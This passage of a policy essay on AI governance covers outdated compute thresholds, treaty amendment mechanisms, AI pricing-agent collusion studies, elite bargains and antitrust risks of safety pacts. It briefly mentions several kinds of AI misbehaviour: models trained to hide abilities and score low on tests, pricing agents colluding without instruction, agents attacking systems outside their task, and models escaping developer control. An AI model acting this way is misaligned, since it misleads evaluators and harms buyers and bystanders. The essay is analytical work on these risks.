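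This may be enough for the duties the law contains, because publishing a framework and reporting an incident cost little, and a company that hides an incident also risks its reputation. It would not be enough to enforce a waiting period. If a company with $500 million in revenue could earn an extra 1 percent, or $5 million, by skipping a 60-day wait, the fine would have to exceed $6.25 million to deter it, assuming the same chance of detection. The GDPR's maximum fine for large companies is 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be $20 million for this company and would rise as its revenue grew.

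Congress has moved more slowly than the states, though the bills before it are more ambitious. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in December and judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

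None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, a position that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). This freedom lets the quickest of fifty legislatures respond to a new development while Congress is still holding hearings. Companies then have to follow several sets of rules, but so far these have been fairly similar.

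### How a computing limit goes out of date

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold was a reasonable stand-in for the most capable models when the legislature chose it, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves about every four and a half months. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, both below the threshold.

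The table shows how much more a developer can get out of 10^26 operations by the end of several delays.

| Delay | Example | Gain within the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 65 days | From the White House accord to its first dates | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | From Anthropic's June call to those dates | 2.4 times |
| 18 months | From the passage of the SAFE AI Act to most of its measures | 15 times |
| 3 years | The override of state laws in the June draft | 216 times |

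In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing the models took. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained even one model above that threshold keeps some duties, but it need not publish a transparency report for a model below it. A treaty that only banned training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of these Claude models.

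The parties could build the decline into the agreement by dividing the limit by six each year, but they would need to know well how fast efficiency improves. After two years, the limit would be four times too loose if efficiency had really improved twelvefold a year, and four times too strict if it had improved threefold.

A falling limit also applies to more developers. A modern chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations but only 80 days to perform 2.8 × 10^24. Many companies and some universities could run that many chips for 80 days. The inspection methods that Baker and colleagues propose are meant for thousands of chips, so inspectors would have more developers to check, some with training runs small enough to be hard to detect.

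### Changing a number without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol deals with this by treating changes of degree differently from changes of kind. To speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers, the parties can adopt an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that the majority includes most of the richer countries and most of the poorer ones. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

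The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. The parties have not needed to force a vote, but a government has less reason to hold out when it knows that the others can outvote it. This history also offers some hope for the White House accord, since a weak agreement can become strict if it contains a way to tighten it, though the accord so far has none.

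Adding a new group of chemicals is much slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties agreed to cover HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. That amendment took effect in January 2019, and the United States joined in October 2022. In an AI treaty, lowering a computing limit would be like tightening the limit on a chemical already covered, while adding a rule for an ability that nobody had when the treaty was signed would be like adding a new group of chemicals. AI progress will keep requiring both kinds of change.

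Governments sped up larger changes to shipping rules by treating silence as acceptance. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. The 1974 convention keeps slow governments from holding up changes to most technical rules. These amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do.

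Two freight companies can't outvote each other, so they would need a neutral panel to make adjustments. The boards could stay in charge by limiting the panel's power. For instance, the panel might lower the $50,000 threshold above which a director must sign a contract, but never below $25,000, and either board could demand full ratification of any other change. The SAFE AI Act would divide the work similarly within one country, with Congress setting the aim and CAISI setting the numbers. Its sponsors describe it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

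### Limits that keep pace by themselves

An agreement can limit a model's capabilities instead of counting operations. Lifland and colleagues suggest that regulators start by reserving, for example, 70 percent of a company's computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The government would track capabilities with an index that combines many tests, some secret, and adjust the percentages as the results came in.

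A limit based on measured abilities would have covered the Claude models that the 10^26 compute threshold missed. But AI tests were designed for developers who want high scores. If high scores lead to tighter limits, developers have a reason to make their models score low, for instance by training a model to hide an ability or by delaying the training that would bring it out. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this than those who see only the finished model.

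A rule can also be based on time, which is easy to measure. Amodei's waiting period works this way once the parties agree on which models are significantly more capable. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That delay is the same length in 2030 as in 2027, however much computing a model takes.

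The freight companies could agree to use only software that has been on sale for a year. An inspector would only need to check a version number, and the boards would have a year to see how each release behaved elsewhere. The rule would not keep people in charge by itself, since last year's software may be good enough to run the company. It would also become harder to enforce if progress sped up, because a company that cheated would then have software further ahead of its rival's.

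If the pact lets software do anything it doesn't forbid, every month of delay in negotiating new limits helps the company that wants to delegate. The boards could instead list what software may do and leave everything else to people. Directors would then keep deciding which cities to serve until both boards agreed to delegate that decision, so slow negotiations would leave the limit in place. But harmless improvements would also have to wait for agreement, while a third company outside the pact could adopt them without waiting.

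Automatic triggers can tighten an agreement's terms without a vote. Suppose faster software steadily raises what a lone delegator earns from 4 to 6 over two years. If the inspector catches 80 percent of breaches, a fixed penalty of 2 stops deterring them after about seven months. The companies could instead tie the penalty to a cheat's profits, so that it grows with the incentive to cheat.

Triggers work best when they depend on facts that nobody can dispute, such as revenue in a company's audited accounts. They are less reliable when a company judges for itself whether it has reached the threshold. METR, for example, doubted that Anthropic was still below its own early warning threshold.

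Expiry dates force the parties to reconsider an agreement but don't guarantee a better one. If a pact lapses without a replacement, a company that wants to delegate can stall the renewal talks until the limit disappears. The companies could instead have a stricter rule take effect on the expiry date, which would give the company more eager to delegate a reason to negotiate. That company will probably anticipate this and ask for something in return before it signs.

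### Whether AI speeds up the slow parts

Diplomats have sometimes drafted treaties quickly. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text of a nuclear test ban in Moscow in about ten days. Their countries had been negotiating about tests since 1958. The main obstacle was that instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviets, who suspected spying, offered three. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union continued for decades.

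Faster drafting with AI would have saved very little of those five years. Suppose an AI treaty takes 24 months: three for drafting and technical work, nine for bargaining over inspections, and twelve for approval at home. If AI makes the drafting and technical work ten times faster, the treaty still takes more than 21 months. If a trusted AI inspector also cuts the bargaining to three months, it takes a little over 15. By then, a computing limit that was right at the start of the process would be nearly ten times too loose.

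AI could save the most time by improving verification, because an instrument that could tell explosions from earthquakes would have settled much of the 1963 argument over a nuclear test ban. But rivals need time to test an AI inspector before they rely on it, so testing has to start before the talks do. The July statement's request for tools makes sense for this reason, even though it included no request to slow down.

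Approval at home is harder to speed up, because much of the delay comes from people who disagree. President Trump postponed an order on early government access to AI models in May and signed it in June. By then, the voluntary review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Faster drafting would not have helped, since the delay produced a shorter review that suited the industry. Administrative work also runs late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) lists a Commerce Department evaluation of state AI laws among the overdue tasks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard 90 days after that evaluation identified conflicting laws, so the Commission's work was delayed too. AI could probably have drafted the evaluation in a day, but officials would still have had to decide which states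 they were willing to anger.

Companies that favor regulation in general may also resist particular terms. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized a draft that Anthropic was circulating in October as weaker than a bill already before Congress. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed considerably tougher terms. An AI adviser could have explained to legislators within minutes how the two proposals differed, but it could not have told them which one Anthropic would still support once a rival gained ground.

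Politics can move fast after a shock. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI companies' leaders agreed in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Governments that already have a tested inspector and a finished draft agreement when the next shock comes could act within weeks, and AI can do a lot of that preparation. But whoever wrote the draft may get terms that nobody else has had time to question.

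The freight boards can prepare in a similar way. Their AI advisers could watch for new releases and start drafting changes as soon as one threatened to make the pact obsolete. Faster drafting would barely shorten the boards' eight-week ratification procedure, because most of that time is for the directors to think. If each version of the pact stays useful for six months, the boards can start the procedure for the next version after four months and always have a working limit. If each version stays useful for only six weeks, they have to either approve changes they haven't had time to understand or let the pact become obsolete before its replacement is ratified.

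## When an agreement works against people outside it

If the freight pact works, the two companies could use the same proxies, inspector and arbiter to fix prices. Anything that helps rivals keep their agreements also helps them keep agreements that hurt their customers, their workers or a weaker state.

### A successful bargain that destroys value

Suppose two sellers compete to sell a product that costs 10 to make. The price is 10 and they sell 100 units. They then agree to charge 14, and sales fall to 80. The sellers now earn 4 on each unit, or 320 in total, all of it paid by the people who still buy the product. The other 20 buyers give up a product that was worth between 10 and 14 to them. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, it was worth 12 on average, so they lose an average of 2 each, or 40 in total. Buyers lose 360 altogether, 40 more than the sellers gain.

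According to the Coasean argument, the buyers could pay the sellers between 320 and 360 to keep the price at 10, and AI agents might make that deal easy to negotiate. But the buyers would be paying more than 3 a unit to avoid a harm the sellers created, and each buyer would prefer to let the others pay.

The sellers' payoffs could match the freight table. Each gets 3 if both keep the price high and 1 if both compete, but if one undercuts the other, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers don't show whether an agreement protects people or exploits them, because they leave out everyone who isn't a party. The freight table likewise leaves out the companies' customers. Joint restraint gains the two companies 4 in total, so if customers lose 5 from slower quotes, the pact does more harm than good, even though both boards want it.

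Workers can also lose when their employers cooperate to end a race the employers all dislike, such as a bidding war for engineers. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by employees who accused them of agreeing not to recruit one another's staff.

### Software that keeps prices high

Sellers' software may raise prices without any agreement. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which simple programs learned by trial and error to set prices against each other. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They typically ended up with 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Mitigating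 Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors might also be able to exploit such programs.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents ordinary written instructions to seek long-run profit. The agents set prices for 300 rounds, and their prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers reminded them that lower prices usually sell more units, the markup shrank but did not disappear.

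In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this survives when the sellers differ. Their agents, based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to look when maximizing profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
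|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and type of software lowered prices, but a difference in model size barely lowered them because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

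There is also some evidence from real markets. Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software arrived in 2017. According to Keppo and colleagues, the study found that profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted such software.

Collusion may also take forms that are harder to notice than a high price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI-run firms divided up markets without communicating. It also cites work in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so having their own agents may not be enough to protect buyers.

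Intent alignment does little to protect the buyers, because the pricing agents work for the sellers. A seller that wants to obey the law can tell its agent not to collude, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. But a less scrupulous seller can leave out those instructions.

In these results, collusion was strongest among a few patient sellers with similar software and good information about each other, and the freight pact depends on much the same conditions. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators restrict data-sharing and encourage companies to use different algorithms. Both measures would help the freight companies' customers, but they could make it harder for the boards to check and trust each other.

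### The rent-setting case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued it. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that the software used this data to recommend what each should charge. Such an arrangement would let landlords coordinate without speaking to one another.

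In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software could no longer use competitors' private data to set current rents, and could train on private data only if it was at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Separately, Greystar and other landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle claims by renters.

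The freight companies' AI inspector would also see both companies' private prices, which is another reason to let it report only whether each company complied. The pact should forbid the inspector's supplier from using the records to sell pricing advice.

### When an intermediary cannot help sellers collude

Regulators can sometimes change the payoffs so that no intermediary can make collusion work. In their February 2026 paper, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg worked out exactly when players get the same outcome whether or not they let an intermediary act for them.

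A powerful intermediary can keep the sellers' prices high, just as it can keep both freight companies restrained, because each seller could guarantee itself only 1 by competing. Now suppose the government fines every seller that charges the high price 2.1. If both charge it, they keep 0.9 each, or 1.8 in total. If only one does, it ends up with −2.1 and its rival gets 4, for a total of 1.9. Both totals are less than the 2 they earn together by competing. Any plan that includes a high price therefore leaves at least one seller with an average of less than 1, and that seller will refuse to hand over its decisions to the intermediary.

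Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg proved that games of this type, which they call enforcement games, are the only ones where even the strongest intermediary makes no difference. In these games, the payoffs can be rescaled so that one outcome has the highest total and each player can guarantee its share of that total by acting alone.

They also studied contests, such as research races, in which players might agree to put in less effort and share the prize. In broad classes of two-player contests, an intermediary cannot sustain such an agreement if it cannot punish players who leave and the contest has an equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing its own choice. Such an intermediary would also be unable to slow a research race between two AI developers.

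A fine for restraint would break up the freight pact as easily as the cartel, so a regulator has to judge an agreement by its effects on people outside it.

### Bargains among elites

Rival states have settled their differences at a weaker state's expense. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, which eased a dispute that might have led to war. Poland lost more than a quarter of its territory. The bargain worked well for the three powers, and by 1795 they had divided the rest of Poland among themselves.

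Inside a country, leaders have had to consider the public partly because they have needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI loyal to a few leaders could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate now protects everyone else.

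Suppose a government and the largest companies can agree to cut the public's share of national income from 40 percent to 10 percent, which would gain them 30 points. If a general strike would cost them 50 points, they can expect to lose from the cut if they think a strike is more than 60 percent likely. If AI does most of the work and a strike would cost them only 5 points, they gain even if a strike is certain.

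Competition between elites has sometimes protected the public. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives, competing with the Liberals, gave the vote to many working men in towns, roughly doubling the electorate in England and Wales. If the two parties could have made a binding agreement not to outbid each other for popular support, those men might have waited much longer for the vote. People could have loyal AI representatives and still lose out in this way, like the monkeys in Duvenaud's analogy.

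The argument is weaker while elections can still remove leaders, because leaders need votes even if they no longer need anyone's work. The public can also use AI to expose a secret deal and organize against it. The most dangerous elite bargains would be those that limit elections, courts or access to AI, because they could make later resistance much harder. Nobody has good data on how likely such bargains are.

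### Why a safety pact may be illegal

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing at other people's expense, but it can also stop agreements that would protect the public. The main American law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, normally including those between competitors to limit output. A joint pause would commit AI companies to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might condemn it outright as an agreement to limit output.

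Even a court that weighs benefits against harms might not count safety as a benefit. An American engineers' society banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, so it runs little legal risk. Felstead points out that commitments, inspections and penalties make a joint pause more effective but also help prove that the companies made an agreement. Each company could instead sign its own contract with the same auditor. He considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still stop another company's work.

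This risk became a practical concern in September 2026. Amodei had written that some safety talks between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. ABC News reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing AI safety. Altman's position is reasonable for steps a company can take alone, such as hosting embedded evaluators, but much less certain for a joint limit on the pace of development.

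On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not call the safety concerns fake. The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. According to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking the government for regulation.

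### Whether to exempt safety agreements

The proposed exemptions differ greatly in scope. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to protect AI companies when they share information about threats. The bill would not cover an agreement to slow down. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors.

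The best argument for an exemption is that the threat of a lawsuit can stop a useful agreement even if the companies would probably win. Suppose the companies have 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a three-month pause makes the service worth 10 percent less to subscribers during those months. The loss is $300 million, but successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect triple damages, or $900 million. Legal costs would add to that, so a general counsel could reasonably advise against joining the pause.

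By contrast, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Leading developers could use an exemption to delay costly improvements, protect their prices or keep out smaller rivals. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many preferred guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department states its view of a proposed agreement. But such guidance does not bind consumers or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

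Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require a pause when models reach specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The SAFE AI Act's mandatory limits could work this way. The White House accord largely avoids the problem because it includes no duty to slow down.

Until Congress acts, a temporary antitrust exemption for specific safety terms might be worth having if officials attend the talks and publish the terms. The Defense Production Act provides a precedent by giving companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government supervises. A broad exemption is much harder to justify because the companies would decide for themselves which restraints were necessary for safety.

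### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Companies can help write the law, so leaving the limits to Congress does not guarantee that outsiders get a say. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.

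Critics objected that the draft made dangerous models harder to stop. The court would have to consider a ban's harm to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Hashim did think the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment were better than those in the rival FRONTIER Act.

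Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and had left out its newest ideas on pacing because it was still working on them. Within days of the draft leaking beyond those offices, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

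### Four questions to ask about a pact

Four questions help to tell a protective agreement from a cartel.

| Question | Price cartel | Pact against AI-only dismissals | Pact to delay model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Buyers | Mainly employers | Customers who wait for better models |
| Who took part? | Sellers | Employers, and unions if invited | Leading developers |
| Are the terms public? | Usually not | They can be | They can be, though private talks may come first |
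| Can outsiders challenge them? | Only if they find out | Yes, if dismissed workers can appeal | Yes, in court, unless an exemption prevents it |

Suppose a group of employers agrees that a person must decide every dismissal after hearing from the worker. If each decision takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, an employer that dismisses 1,000 people a year pays $180,000 annually. The agreement benefits workers, but if the employers exchange personnel records to prove compliance, they may learn what their rivals pay and use this to hold wages down. To prevent that, they could have an inspector check the records without passing on pay data, give unions a role in writing the rules, and let dismissed workers appeal to an independent arbitrator.

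They should publish the rules but not the pay data, because publishing such data can help companies coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, probably because each supplier could now see when another was undercutting it.

A pact to delay AI models is harder to judge because customers bear the cost and the developers may benefit. If nobody can release a better model, each developer can keep charging for its old one and spend less on staying ahead. The delay may still be worthwhile. If a new model would save customers $100 million a month, a 60-day delay costs them about $200 million. The expected benefit exceeds that cost if the delay reduces the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points.

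Developers that profit from the delay should not make that estimate. An outside body could make it and publish its reasoning, so that smaller developers and customers could challenge it. The delay should end on a fixed date unless that body finds a reason to extend it. The developers could also be required to spend the money they save on safety research that anyone can use. If the pact also set subscription prices, that clause would have nothing to do with safety, and a court should treat it like the sellers' agreement to charge 14.
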